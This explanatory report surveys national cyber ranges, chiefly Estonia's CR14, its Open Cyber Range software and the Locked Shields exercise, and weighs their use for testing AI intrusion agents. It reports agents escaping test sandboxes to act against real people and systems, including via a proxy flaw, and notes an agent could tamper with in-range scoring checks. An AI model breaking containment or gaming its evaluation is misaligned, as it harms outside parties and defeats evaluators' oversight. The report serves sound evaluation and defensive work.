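# National cyber ranges outside the United States and their use for testing AI intrusion agents

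## What is a cyber range, and what does a test of an AI intruder need from one?

A cyber range is an isolated, controllable copy of networks and computers where people can launch real attacks, with real malicious software, without harming anyone. Universities, companies, armies and government agencies use ranges to train staff, hold exercises and test equipment. Several states, including Estonia, Czechia, Finland, Norway, Japan, Singapore and China, fund or run large ones.

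Advances in AI have created a possible second use for these facilities in testing AI intrusion agents. These agents are language models with tools, such as a command line, that plan and carry out network break-ins with little or no human help. Governments and AI developers want to know how far such an agent would get inside a company's network, and a range is the closest safe substitute for a real one. But most ranges were developed to train people, and testing an AI attacker requires some things that a training class doesn't need.

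### The parts of a range

The European Cyber Security Organisation's buyers' guide, *Cyber Range Features Checklist & List of European Providers* (2025), defines a cyber range as a platform for building and running copies of an organisation's digital environment: its office computers, its physical systems, the people who use them, the attacks on them, and any outside internet services they depend on.

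The machines can be physical devices or virtual machines, which are complete computers that exist only as software. One server can run many virtual machines. In *Towards Automated Cyber Range Design*, Ear, Remy and Xu (2023) reduced 45 range designs from the research literature to six types, from rooms of physical equipment through private and public clouds to setups that run on the trainees' own desktop computers. All six include a separate management area from which the operators build, watch and repair the rest of the range.

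Networks connect the machines, and programs imitate the staff and generate ordinary traffic, since an attacker in a silent network would stand out at once. A scenario specifies which machines exist, which weaknesses they have, where the attacker starts and what counts as success. Some ranges write the scenario in a scenario definition language (SDL), a text format from which software can build the whole environment. Scoring tools track who has reached which goal, and monitoring tools record what happens on the machines and between them. Ear and colleagues warn that the monitoring sensors add programs and traffic of their own to the network, which can spoil an experiment.

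A barrier separates the whole range from the internet. ECSO's checklist lists this barrier as a convenience setting. The buyer chooses whether machines inside may go online to install software, and can make this choice separately for each scenario.

How faithful the copy is depends on the mix of emulation and simulation. Emulation means running the real software and protocols, on virtual or physical machines. Simulation means modelling their behaviour mathematically and keeping only the properties that matter for the purpose. An emulated mail server has the bugs of the real product, and an attacker can exploit them. A simulated one is a set of rules about how mail servers respond, and nobody can break into it by a route that the modeller left out. A test of an intruder therefore needs emulation for everything the intruder may touch, while a water pump at the far end of the network can be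 a few equations. (Officials and journalists often use "simulated" for both.)

Exercises divide participants into teams named by colour. The red team attacks, the blue team defends, a white team of instructors or referees runs the event, and a green team keeps the range working. In a live-fire exercise, the attack and defence happen in real time on running systems.

Ear and colleagues found that most cyber ranges are for security training, while others are for testing physical control systems. ECSO's checklist began as a procurement list for an Irish higher-education programme, and it still has entries for marking learners and exporting their results to course software. Students can still learn if their copies of the range differ a little, or if a machine crashes and the instructor moves the group along, but either problem may invalidate a measurement.

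### Eight requirements

A range fit for testing AI intrusion agents has to meet eight requirements.

1. The operators can rebuild a sandbox identically between runs. A sandbox is one isolated instance of a scenario, for a single team, trainee or test run, and an intruder leaves altered files and accounts behind in it. At the US research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, observed one model saving time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target. Infrastructure as code, the practice of building machines and networks automatically from text files, makes clean rebuilds cheap.

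2. The range can run several sandboxes at once. An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single run proves little, and long runs in single file take weeks. ECSO lists parallel instances as something for buyers to ask about, which suggests that not every product offers them.

3. The range keeps full logs of the attacker's actions, together with the exact configuration that the agent faced. In summer 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went back over more than 141,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Nobody can make that search without records.

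4. There is a way to connect a model without opening the range. The strongest models usually run on their developers' servers, so an agent inside the range has to exchange text with a machine outside it. An air-gapped range, one with no network connection to the outside, rules that out unless the tester can bring the model in. In October 2026 three US agencies recommended that testers let agents reach only the addresses on a strict list and send that traffic through a monitored gateway, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

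5. Whatever the agent does stays inside. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned this at its own cost. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 concerns a challenge that the institute ran 122 times with internet access; in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after it had tightened internet access, begun to monitor runs live and reassessed its test designs, as it explained in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The gateway that satisfies the fourth requirement is itself a weak point. In an internal OpenAI test, SC Media recounts, models got out through an unknown flaw in the proxy that supplied them with software packages.

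6. The scenario has active defenders, meaning people or software that notice an intruder and respond.

7. The model has not seen the scenario. Language models learn from huge collections of public text, and that text may include solutions to well-known exercises. A model that has read the solution shows its memory, and the score overstates its skill. A range that gives the same published scenario to class after class is poorly placed on this point.

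8. The rules let outsiders use the range and publish what they find. Some ranges hold classified material, and their operators may turn testers away or forbid them to publish. SC Media's columnist would add a clause to the contract: if the operator discovers months later that an environment had a faulty configuration, it must be able to tell the customer whether the customer's runs passed through it.

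### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

AISI built its ranges for AI agents from the start, so they show what the requirements mean in practice. The institute had relied on chat-based questions and then on capture-the-flag (CTF) problems, in which a player breaks into a prepared target to find a hidden string. By April 2026 the CTF problems were becoming too easy. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, succeeded on expert-level problems 73% of the time, while no model could complete any of them before April 2025. A CTF problem also tests one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines.

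AISI built The Last Ones to fill that gap. It copies a small corporate network. The attacker starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. On *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page of the US security company SpecterOps, AISI thanks the company for helping to design and build AISI's ranges.

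Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16 and never completed all 32. Counting steps is useful because a pass-or-fail score would have put Opus 4.6 level with models that barely started. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at that limit. A second range, Cooling Tower, centres on operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical processes such as water treatment or power supply. Mythos Preview failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

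A month later, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the first model's rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be partly luck, but the first success on Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to chance.

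AISI concluded from these results only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. The Last Ones had no defenders or defensive tools, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

The next range, Zero Energy, was supposed to be much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has separate corporate, management and research zones, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection software on the machines. The agent had to gain administrator control of the research zone, starting without any login credentials for it. AISI planted no route to that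 goal, so a model could not have memorised an official solution.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours reported in the headlines, but its median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours, at a cost of $429. Eleven runs of that length, one after another, would take almost three weeks, which is the practical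 reason for the second requirement.

Three things made the test easier than AISI had planned or than a real network would be. A misconfigured router gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended, so the runs tested an intruder who was already inside. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly on virtual machines nested inside other virtual machines, a limit of emulation that weakened the defence. Finally, the range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms.

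AISI nevertheless calls its figures a floor. That is reasonable for the models' abilities, since better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could all improve the results. But the figures could be too high or too low as a forecast for attacks on real companies. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading them as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the copied network may be more secure than many live ones.

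### The argument for active defenders

In an earlier study at RAND, Sperisen and colleagues gave beginners up to eight hours to solve CTF problems and tested whether the chatbots of August 2025 helped. The participants almost never solved the harder problems, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. In 2026 the researchers gave the same problems to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with instructions that took no security knowledge to write. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers concluded that CTF problems were close to saturation and that ranges full of passive, vulnerable machines would soon follow. Tests of attack alone also leave out how AI helps defenders. Assessments would therefore probably have to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

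RAND's own experiments cover only CTFs, and for ranges its report relies on AISI's account of Mythos Preview. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) had similarly argued in April that static ranges are becoming easier for agents. Results on the Zero Energy range have since provided more direct evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and both Astra models succeeded every time, so the range now separates the stronger models only by time and cost. Harder passive ranges may also be too easy by the time they are finished. Zero Energy took five months to build, while AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models beat that trend.

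Human defenders are expensive, and Sperisen and colleagues concede that using them makes the result depend on their skill. Defensive software adds to the cost. Of the 241 free security tools that Ear and colleagues catalogued, 205 were for attack or forensics, since vendors have a reason to charge for defence. Human defenders also learn from one run to the next and cannot be reset, so the sixth requirement conflicts with the first. Software defenders do start every run in the same state, but Zero Energy's automated protection stopped neither Astra model. How AI intruders fare when competent people respond to alerts remains an open question, and the ranges that host live-fire exercises already bring such people together.

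## Who controls Estonia's CR14, and what can outsiders use there?

Some of the largest of these exercises run on CR14, a range in central Tallinn that belongs to the Estonian Ministry of Defence. Allied armies and government agencies are its main users, and most of their people connect from home. Companies and universities can use one part of it, the Open Cyber Range. That part's software is free to download, so outside groups can also run it on their own servers.

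### From an army range to a state foundation

The range existed before it was named CR14. In a job advertisement, CR14 dates its team's first large exercises to 2011. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Open Cyber Range (OCR)*, a project plan from about 2020, says the range began operating in 2012 and puts the investment since then at about €10 million. NATO's yearly cyber defence exercise, Cyber Coalition, has taken place in Estonia since 2013, according to Postimees' *Tallinnas algas täna suur NATO küberõppus*. After NATO's 2014 Wales summit, the Estonian equipment became the basis of a NATO Cyber Range, according to *Innovation in cyber security*, apparently a draft of CR14's website.

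In April 2019 the Ministry of Defence opened a training centre called CR14 in a former college building at Rävala 14, which is probably where the 14 comes from. Delfi's *Министерство обороны открыло учебный центр по кибербезопасности* reported that the Defence Forces would soon move their range equipment into the building. When the centre opened, more than 5,000 people from over 30 countries had already taken part in exercises on the Estonian and NATO ranges.

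On 1 January 2021 the ministry set up Foundation CR14 to run the ranges. The foundation does defence-related cyber research, organises training, promotes international cooperation and sells security services. The state owns and operates it, although Misheva's *CR14 Foundation Estonia*, on an EU website, lists it as a non-governmental organisation, which may fit its legal form.

### Four ranges with one owner

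The foundation runs four ranges, all of which the ministry had already named in its 2017 cybersecurity policy. They differ mainly in who may use them.

| Range | Intended users | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian Cyber Range | Estonian public bodies and partner governments | Government use only |
| NATO Cyber Range | NATO, its member states and invited partners | Government use, with industry as guests |
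| Open Cyber Range | Companies, start-ups, universities | Unclassified |
| Classified Cyber Range | Users cleared for secret information | Above unclassified |

The ministry reserves the Estonian range for dealings between governments, and its project plan keeps that rule for the future. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Tallinn, also uses the Estonian range for research. NATO uses the NATO range for two exercises, Cyber Coalition and CWIX, and in CWIX allies check that their systems work together. NATO appears to be more a tenant than an owner of the NATO range, since it grew out of Estonian infrastructure.

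e-Estonia, the country's digital-state showcase, describes the Open Cyber Range as the one for the entire private sector. CR14 also planned to make it a test site for DIANA, NATO's programme for defence start-ups. Little is public about the classified range. Delfi reported in 2019 that a range for work with state secrets was in development, and CR14's own description goes no further than work that "might sometimes extend beyond the limits of unclassified".

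Fiorenza, in *NATO practises collective cyber defence during Cyber Coalition 2025*, reported for the defence publisher Janes that CR14 is the only cyber centre with NATO accreditation, which extends to NATO Secret, the second-highest of the alliance's four levels. The accreditation covers the whole centre and allows secret material into the building, but it doesn't make every exercise there secret. NATO lets journalists watch Cyber Coalition, for example.

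The Estonian range is home to Locked Shields, the largest international live-fire exercise, and to Crossed Swords, an exercise for attacking teams, according to CR14. EEA Grants' *Open Cyber Range (OCR)*, the funder's record of the project, names the Open Cyber Range instead in almost identical wording, probably because someone copied a sentence about the wrong range. Locked Shields was already running on the existing Estonian range when the ministry wrote its plan for the Open Cyber Range, which was not fully ready until June 2024. The ministry wanted a separate environment because the existing range would stay closed to industry.

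### How foreign forces use CR14

NATO's Allied Command Transformation led the 2025 Cyber Coalition exercise, which ran from 28 November to 4 December. People from industry and universities took part. Fiorenza reported more than 1,300 participants from 29 NATO countries and seven partner countries, including Japan, South Korea and Ukraine, but only around 200 of them were in Tallinn.

The 2026 exercise was larger. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) gives 1,800 participants, which matches the Financial Times figure cited in LB.ua's *НАТО провів свої наймасштабніші кібернавчання* (2026). La Nouvelle Tribune's *Guerre hybride* (2026) reports more than 2,000. Each national team defended a digital version of its own country, instead of an imaginary ally as in earlier exercises, against ransomware, data theft and attacks on satellite links and power grids. A red team of NATO hackers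 played the enemy.

Ireland's team of more than 90 people, based at an army barracks in Dublin, included civilians from the health service and 18 from the electricity company ESB. The ESB staff helped defend a virtual Irish power grid. ESB got its seat through the Irish state, and a foreign company without government backing would have no obvious way in. The new scenarios may make governments even more careful about admitting outsiders, because every country adapts them to its real infrastructure.

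Alan Sewell, one of the exercise's lead planners, told The Irish Times that "at the moment, we don't use AI within the exercise". The planners have security and ethical concerns about using it there. This doesn't prevent AI testing elsewhere at CR14, but one of the range's biggest customers has not yet tried it.

US units used CR14 on a smaller scale in May 2026, as part of the US Army's yearly exercise series in Europe. *Maryland Guard and Estonian partners defend critical infrastructure in dynamic cyber exercise* (Ames, 2026) reports that more than 40 members of the Maryland National Guard, Estonia's partner since 1993, took part. The range held copies of power grids, railway control systems and military networks. The defenders sat together, while the attackers worked from several sites across the city so neither side could overhear the other. Members of the Estonian Defence Forces played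 the red team, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Sword 26* (2026). The organisers kept control of the objectives and outcomes, which suits training but would limit what anyone could measure.

The British Ministry of Defence led a week-long exercise on CR14 from Singapore, with more than 2,500 people from 29 countries in 36 teams. Day and Spiva's *Tines Joins Defence Cyber Marvel 2026 in Singapore* describes the event and calls the platform the CR14 NATO Cyber Range. The account comes from Tines, an automation company that had good reason to make the event sound impressive. Tines installed more than 40 separate copies of its software on the range for attackers, defenders and organisers. The red team used it to automate parts of its work with an attack-emulation tool.

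Day and Spiva call the environment air-gapped and classified. Teams in Singapore must have had some connection to the machines they worked on in Tallinn, so "air-gapped" probably means the range had no internet access. This matters for the fourth requirement, a way to connect a model without opening the range. Tines met the same restriction by bringing its whole product inside the range. A tester could do that with an AI model whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if the range had enough computing power. For any other model, CR14 would have to allow a monitored connection.

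CR14 also advertises directly to companies. Its offer at a space-industry fair, *Cyber Exercises and Trainings* (2025), claims experience with more than 6,000 participants and over 6,000 virtual systems. These figures come from CR14's own marketing and may describe its biggest exercises, but even a fraction of that capacity would hold many copies of a small corporate network.

### Has the Space Cyber Range opened?

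CR14 is due to get a fifth range, for satellites and the systems that control them. In January 2025 the European Space Agency (ESA) signed a two-year contract worth more than €2.5 million with an Estonian consortium led by Spaceit. According to ESA's *Estonia to host Europe's new space cybersecurity testing ground* (2025), the main customers are small and medium-sized space companies, which are to build virtual copies of their satellites and look for weaknesses before launch. Organisations from Hungary, Italy, Czechia and Switzerland had already shown interest.

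The partners planned to open the space cyber range in Tallinn in 2026, Via Satellite (2025) reported. It doesn't appear to have opened fully. In April 2026 Estonia's president, Alar Karis, spoke of what the range "enables", but ERR News' *President*, which covered his visit to ESA, still put full operation in the future. In May, *Space Cyber Range* (2026), a fact sheet from consortium member CGI, described the range as under development. In September CybExer, another member, still gave 2026 as the opening year. In November, Aviation Week's *Estonia Offers Satellite Cybersecurity Test Range* reported that Estonia was still developing the range but already offering it to countries and companies.

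Early customers may be able to test something before the official opening. The two-year contract ends in January 2027, so a short delay would not be surprising. CR14 designed this range with foreign companies in mind from the beginning, which makes it interesting for tests of AI intruders. However, it would test an agent's skill with satellite systems, which is narrower than testing how far the agent gets in an office network.

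### How the Open Cyber Range builds an exercise

The Open Cyber Range is the part of CR14 that outside researchers could most easily use. The Estonian Ministry of Defence offers it to customers in any field for exercises, digital copies of real systems and product testing. Customers can agree on needs and goals with CR14's staff, who then help run the exercise on the foundation's hardware. Since June 2024, customers have also been able to design the whole exercise themselves.

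CR14, Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) built the Open Cyber Range (OCR) software together. *What is OCR?* divides it into a scenario definition language (SDL), a library called Deputy and a management program called Ranger. Smaller programs called handlers pass Ranger's instructions to the software that creates the virtual machines.

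An exercise begins as a scenario file, a text file written in the SDL, which a research group at NTNU designed. One of the simplest, in the Norwegian Cyber Range's *First exercise*, defines only a server for the participant to work on, a scoring machine that tracks progress, and a network switch that connects the two. One part of the file lists each machine with its memory, processors and starting image. Another sets the number of copies, the network addresses, the switch each machine joins, and the order in which the machines start.

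The author then adds "features", the term the Norwegian Cyber Range's *SDL Reference Guide* uses for services, configurations and files that go on top of the plain operating system. One feature can depend on another, so that a web server is installed before its settings are added. The author also introduces weaknesses at this stage, such as an outdated service or a careless configuration. The language has a separate heading for vulnerabilities, with categories from a public catalogue of software flaws, but an entry there is only a label. The machine doesn't have a listed flaw unless the author also installs it.

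Scoring uses conditions, which are small programs that check the state of a machine at regular intervals, such as every 30 seconds, and return a number between 0 and 1. A metric turns that number into points, and an evaluation sets the pass mark. With one condition for each stage of an intrusion, a tester could count completed steps much as AISI did on The Last Ones. But a condition runs on a virtual machine inside the exercise, so an agent that gains administrator control of that machine might read the check or tamper with it. A separate scoring machine, as in the Norwegian example, is therefore a good idea for tests of AI agents, provided the agent can't break into it too.

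The file can also schedule events, which occur at a set time or when all their conditions are met. An event can trigger an inject, which may be a fake news report or a command that runs on a machine. Trainers use injects to keep an exercise moving. A tester could use them to build a crude defender that locks an account or cuts a service when a condition detects a suspicious change, though it would respond only to changes its author had anticipated.

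A parser reads the scenario file and checks it against the rules of the language. For instance, a timetable must end after it starts, and a machine can link only to a switch. The other components use the same parser, so they all interpret a scenario in the same way. Some parts of the language are unfinished. An author can name the sender and recipients of an inject, but the parser doesn't use that information yet.

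**The Deputy library.** The scenario file contains only names and settings. The machines, services and scripts are stored in Deputy as packages with a name and a version number, so that many exercises can share them. Open Cyber Range's *Installation validation* shows how an author exports a virtual machine to a single file, adds a short description and publishes the package. A scenario can then call it up by name. If the scenario's author leaves out the version, Deputy supplies the newest one. That is convenient for a class, but in an experiment a package could change between two runs without any change in the scenario file, so a tester should specify the version of every package.

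People use the range through a web application called Ranger. The Norwegian Cyber Range's *Ranger* describes three types of user: clients order exercises, managers build and start them, and participants play. The manager submits the scenario, chooses which handlers will build it and enters the number of deployments. A tester would get several sandboxes at once by raising that number. Copying machines inside one scenario wouldn't work as well, because the scenario language allows only one copy of any machine with a condition attached.

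Open Cyber Range's *VMware handlers* describes the programs that build the range on VMware, a widely used commercial system for running virtual machines. Templater turns a package from Deputy into a template. Machiner creates virtual machines from the template and deletes them afterwards, and Switcher creates and deletes the virtual network switches. Executor installs the features, runs the injects and checks the conditions. A helper called General prepares some packages and lets Ranger search the library.

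Because of limits in VMware's interface, Executor makes one change at a time on each machine and queues the rest, according to Open Cyber Range's *Executor*. A machine with many features takes a while to prepare as a result. The Norwegian Cyber Range's *Executor* describes the same queue in the Norwegian version of the software. Open Cyber Range also has a handler for OpenStack, a free alternative to VMware. Ranger doesn't depend on either system, so a scenario should in principle work on both, though the machine images may need conversion.

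This design works well for the first of the eight requirements, identical rebuilds. The manager deletes the machines an intruder has altered, and Machiner makes new ones from the untouched template. The software does less for the third requirement, full logs. Conditions record whether a goal has been reached, but none of the main components is designed to record every command and connection. A tester would have to add monitoring tools as features and store their output where the agent can't alter it.

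### What the project cost and what it left behind

The money came from Norway Grants, a Norwegian fund for poorer European countries, through a programme for Estonian business. The grant could cover all of the costs, up to €3,331,765. The ministry set aside 30% for basic equipment and another 30% for automation, simulation and monitoring tools, including some to clean the range between activities and detect unauthorised changes. The rest was for technical standards, ready-made content, connections to other ranges and management. EEA Grants gives the final cost as €2,530,363, about a quarter less than the maximum grant.

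The project ran late. The ministry expected a first working version in 2020 and the first small companies to be using it in 2021. By 2022 it aimed to support 30 small or medium-sized companies, help bring ten new products to market and train 100 professionals. The complete platform was ready in June 2024. EEA Grants reports that the partners reached all the main milestones, but its summary has no figures for those three targets.

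The partners concluded that their cooperation would have gone better with "full responsibilities from all parties" from the start. They also regretted that roles were not clearly divided and that useful feedback came only late in the project. The ministry had already listed the risk that universities would fail to deliver the promised functions, and it planned to pay companies to do the work if that happened.

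Another risk on the list was that industry would show little interest. The ministry intended to staff the range through CR14 and charge small companies to use it, a plan that depends on their demand. In spring 2024 CR14 won support from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications for a shared training platform. The platform is for small companies that Estonian law requires to prepare for cyber incidents, and many of these companies have no IT specialist. This may bring steady customers, but it pulls the Open Cyber Range away from research and towards basic training.

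The software appears from public evidence to have attracted few outside users. In March 2026 Open Cyber Range had six public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the most popular had three stars (bookmarks). An unofficial copy of the page for the main program, *Ranger*, lists six contributors and a licence file but no published release. The ministry describes the software as open source and free of licence fees, but anyone who wants to build on it should read the licence and check when the code last changed.

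Running Open Cyber Range independently takes some work. Its *Ranger installation* explains how to set up the server, the database and the handlers, but the instructions download the latest version of ready-made programs from CR14's own servers. A tester who needs the same range next year should save copies of those programs. *Pre requisites* still relies on packages for a 2020 Ubuntu release, which suggests that nobody has revised the guide for some time. A laboratory avoiding VMware's fees would also have to get the OpenStack handler working, which is less thoroughly documented.

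The best evidence that others can use the software comes from the project's own Norwegian partner. According to *What is toolsets?*, the Norwegian Cyber Range at NTNU bases its tools on the Open Cyber Range, and its research group still maintains the scenario language. An outside group with technical questions might get more help by asking NTNU than by waiting for a new release from Tallinn.

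## How is Locked Shields built, run and scored?

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) organises Locked Shields, the largest exercise that CR14 helps to host. The exercise sets teams of skilled defenders against live attackers for two days each year, so it has plenty of active defenders, which AISI's ranges lacked.

The 2026 exercise took place in April. CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations, 16 blue teams and about 8,000 attacks. Each blue team plays a rapid-reaction force helping Berylia, a fictional island state, and defends its own copy of Berylia's networks. One red team attacks all 16 copies on behalf of Crimsonia, Berylia's hostile neighbour.

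### From 60 people to 4,000

Rain Ottis, a TalTech professor who has helped run Locked Shields from the beginning, traces it back to a 2008 exercise between Estonia and Sweden (*Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises*, 2024). Baltic Cyber Shield followed in 2010, and the name Locked Shields dates from 2012. CCDCOE counts from 2010, when four nations and 60 people took part, according to its exercise director, Dan Ungureanu (SecurityWeek, *From 60 to 4,000*, 2025).

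The number of people taking part has grown, but the number of blue teams fell from 22 in 2018 to 18 in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 16 in 2026. With 41 nations in 16 teams, most countries now share a team. *Locked Shields 2026* (Kovacs, 2026) lists that year's three highest-scoring teams as France with Sweden, Latvia with Singapore, and Germany with Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland.

According to SecurityWeek, Locked Shields needed 450 planners and developers in 2025. That is more than seven times the exercise's total attendance in 2010.

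### One network, sixteen copies

The organisers and the red team gather in Tallinn, while most blue teams work from their home countries. Everyone reaches the range through a VPN, an encrypted connection over the public internet. Most of the machines are virtual, and Ottis says all teams begin from identical conditions.

In *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises*, Pihelgas (2019) counted 140 machines in each team's copy in 2018, or 3,080 across 22 teams. The copies have probably grown since. SecurityWeek reported more than 8,000 systems for 17 teams in 2025, or about 470 each if that figure excludes the organisers' own machines.

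CCDCOE made a planning tool, *Providentia*, to keep track of all this and published it on GitHub. Planners use it to define the networks and machines and choose the number of blue teams. Other programs can read the design through an interface. The tool's description covers only planning and design, so separate software presumably creates the machines. CCDCOE says Providentia also works for smaller exercises, and it is one of the few parts of Locked Shields that a laboratory could download.

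Some of the equipment is physical, and in 2018 it included Siemens industrial controllers and flight controllers from the company Threod. By 2024 the exercise had physical components for power, water, air defence, 5G and satellite communications, and the 2026 edition introduced an election system. These devices make the exercise more realistic but harder to repeat, because somebody has to reset a physical controller and each extra copy of the network needs its own hardware or has to share.

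A growing part of the exercise runs in commercial data centres. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) lists cloud-based infrastructure among that year's new features, although some cloud systems had appeared in 2024. Ungureanu told SecurityWeek that the cloud segment would expand in 2026. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), says it supplied the "cloud backbone" for more than half of the exercise's virtual machines in 2026, along with more than 50 cloud accounts for the teams. The claim comes from a promotional post, and CCDCOE's announcement lists AWS only as one partner among many. If the claim is right, CR14 hosted less than half of the virtual machines.

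The cloud segment also makes the exercise less closed. According to AWS, the red team disguised its communication with compromised machines by using more than 100 deployments of CloudFront, Amazon's commercial content-delivery service, which runs on the public internet. Briefed human attackers can be trusted to stay on their targets, but an AI agent with the same tools would need technical limits on where it could connect. However, a range already connected to a commercial cloud would have less trouble connecting to a model on its developer's servers.

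### Two days under attack

*Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė, 2022), written by three people who have worked on the exercise, explains its rules and scoring. Blue teams get one day to explore their networks, followed by two days of attacks, each with two phases. Play lasts eight hours a day. At the start, teams have half an hour without scoring or attacks, which they use to install updates and close obvious holes.

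Blue teams may not launch attacks or disconnect their systems from the network. They have to defend machines while people are using them, as a company would. The red team may use any type of attack, but it follows a campaign plan with timed objectives, which lets the organisers compare how the blue teams coped with the same attack.

*Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026), a TalTech master's thesis on the 2024 exercise, notes that the red team is assumed to know every weakness in the defenders' systems. One defender interviewed for the thesis argued that patching 19 out of 20 serious flaws was therefore as good as patching none. Few real intruders know this much, and an AI agent that had to find the weaknesses itself would face a harder task than the red team does. If the agent received the red team's notes, the test would measure how well it exploits known flaws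 under pressure but would reveal little about its reconnaissance.

Humans carry out the more complex attacks by hand, alongside automated tools. Some attacks need a careless employee. For these, the user simulation team, a group of organisers who play the ordinary staff of Berylia, opens a file or uploads a picture when the red team asks. The organisers assume that the deception has worked, so the exercise doesn't test whether an attacker could trick someone into doing this.

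The red team's members differ in skill, and some objectives take far more effort than others. Workshops before the exercise narrow the skill gap, but Mäses and colleagues admit that the red team still can't treat all blue teams equally. A blue team's losses to attacks therefore depend partly on who attacked it.

### How teams win and lose points

Technical work usually makes up 65–75% of the score. The rest comes from reports, legal questions and dealings with the media. In 2022 the organisers gave the same weight to keeping services running as to withstanding attacks, because a team could otherwise protect its systems by switching them off.

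Automated programs measure whether services are available. In 2018 they checked 1,425 services per team at least once a minute and ran more than 34 million checks over the 16 hours of play. Each service had a weight *W* according to its importance and an uptime *U*, the share of checks it passed, from 0 to 1. Pihelgas's formula simplifies to:

points = *W*<sup>*U*</sup>

A service with a weight of 1,000 earned 1,000 points if it never failed and about 500 if it worked 90% of the time. A service with a weight of 10 would have kept about 8 of its 10 points at the same uptime, so short failures took a larger share of the points from important systems. The organisers replaced this formula with an S-shaped curve in 2021. Mäses and colleagues explain that users may tolerate a short outage, then quickly lose patience, and eventually hardly care whether a service works 5% or 10% of the time. They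 add that nobody has yet shown that real users behave this way.

Some teams have tried to fool the scoring checks by setting up fake services that answer every request, or by replacing a working website with static pages that looked the same. A team that recognised the scoring server could also let it in and block everyone else. Pihelgas therefore designed the scoring system to change its network addresses every five to ten minutes, vary the time between checks and pass itself off as an ordinary web browser. Other scripts imitate a customer who logs in, buys something and confirms that the order was saved.

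The scoring server always starts the check itself, because players could forge status reports from their own machines. The same precaution would be useful in a test of AI agents.

People playing the role of users also try out the systems. They open a support ticket when something doesn't work, and the blue team loses more points the longer the ticket stays open. The red team records its successes, such as a hidden string it has copied or a web page it has defaced, and the blue team loses points for each one. Some automated attacks are scored from event logs, which show whether the attack worked.

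Teams also answer forensic questions about files that contain traces of an attack, and software marks most of the answers. Human judges grade the situation reports, threat intelligence reports, legal analyses and press work from 0 to 12, and software converts the grades into points. The organisers can award bonus points to a team that was affected by a fault in the range, or penalise one that tricked the scoring system.

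The participants don't always understand the result. In a 2022 survey answered by 238 blue-team members, about a tenth of those who could have responded, 13% commented on scoring, most often to ask for clearer rules. Teams also like to compete. When the organisers did not share the rankings in 2021, most teams posted their scores in the general chat, so anyone could work out the order.

### What separated the teams in 2024

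Tammsoo had access to the final report of the 2024 exercise and compared four of the 18 blue teams. The table combines his twelve scoring categories into five groups. It leaves out small bonuses and penalties, so the columns don't add up exactly to the totals.

| | Team F | Team H | Team J | Team P | Average of 18 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 118 | 240 | 285 | 205 | not given |
| Availability and usability | 25,488 | 23,319 | 25,386 | 26,834 | 24,087 |
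| Lost to attacks | −6,361 | −9,610 | −4,291 | −4,658 | −8,938 |
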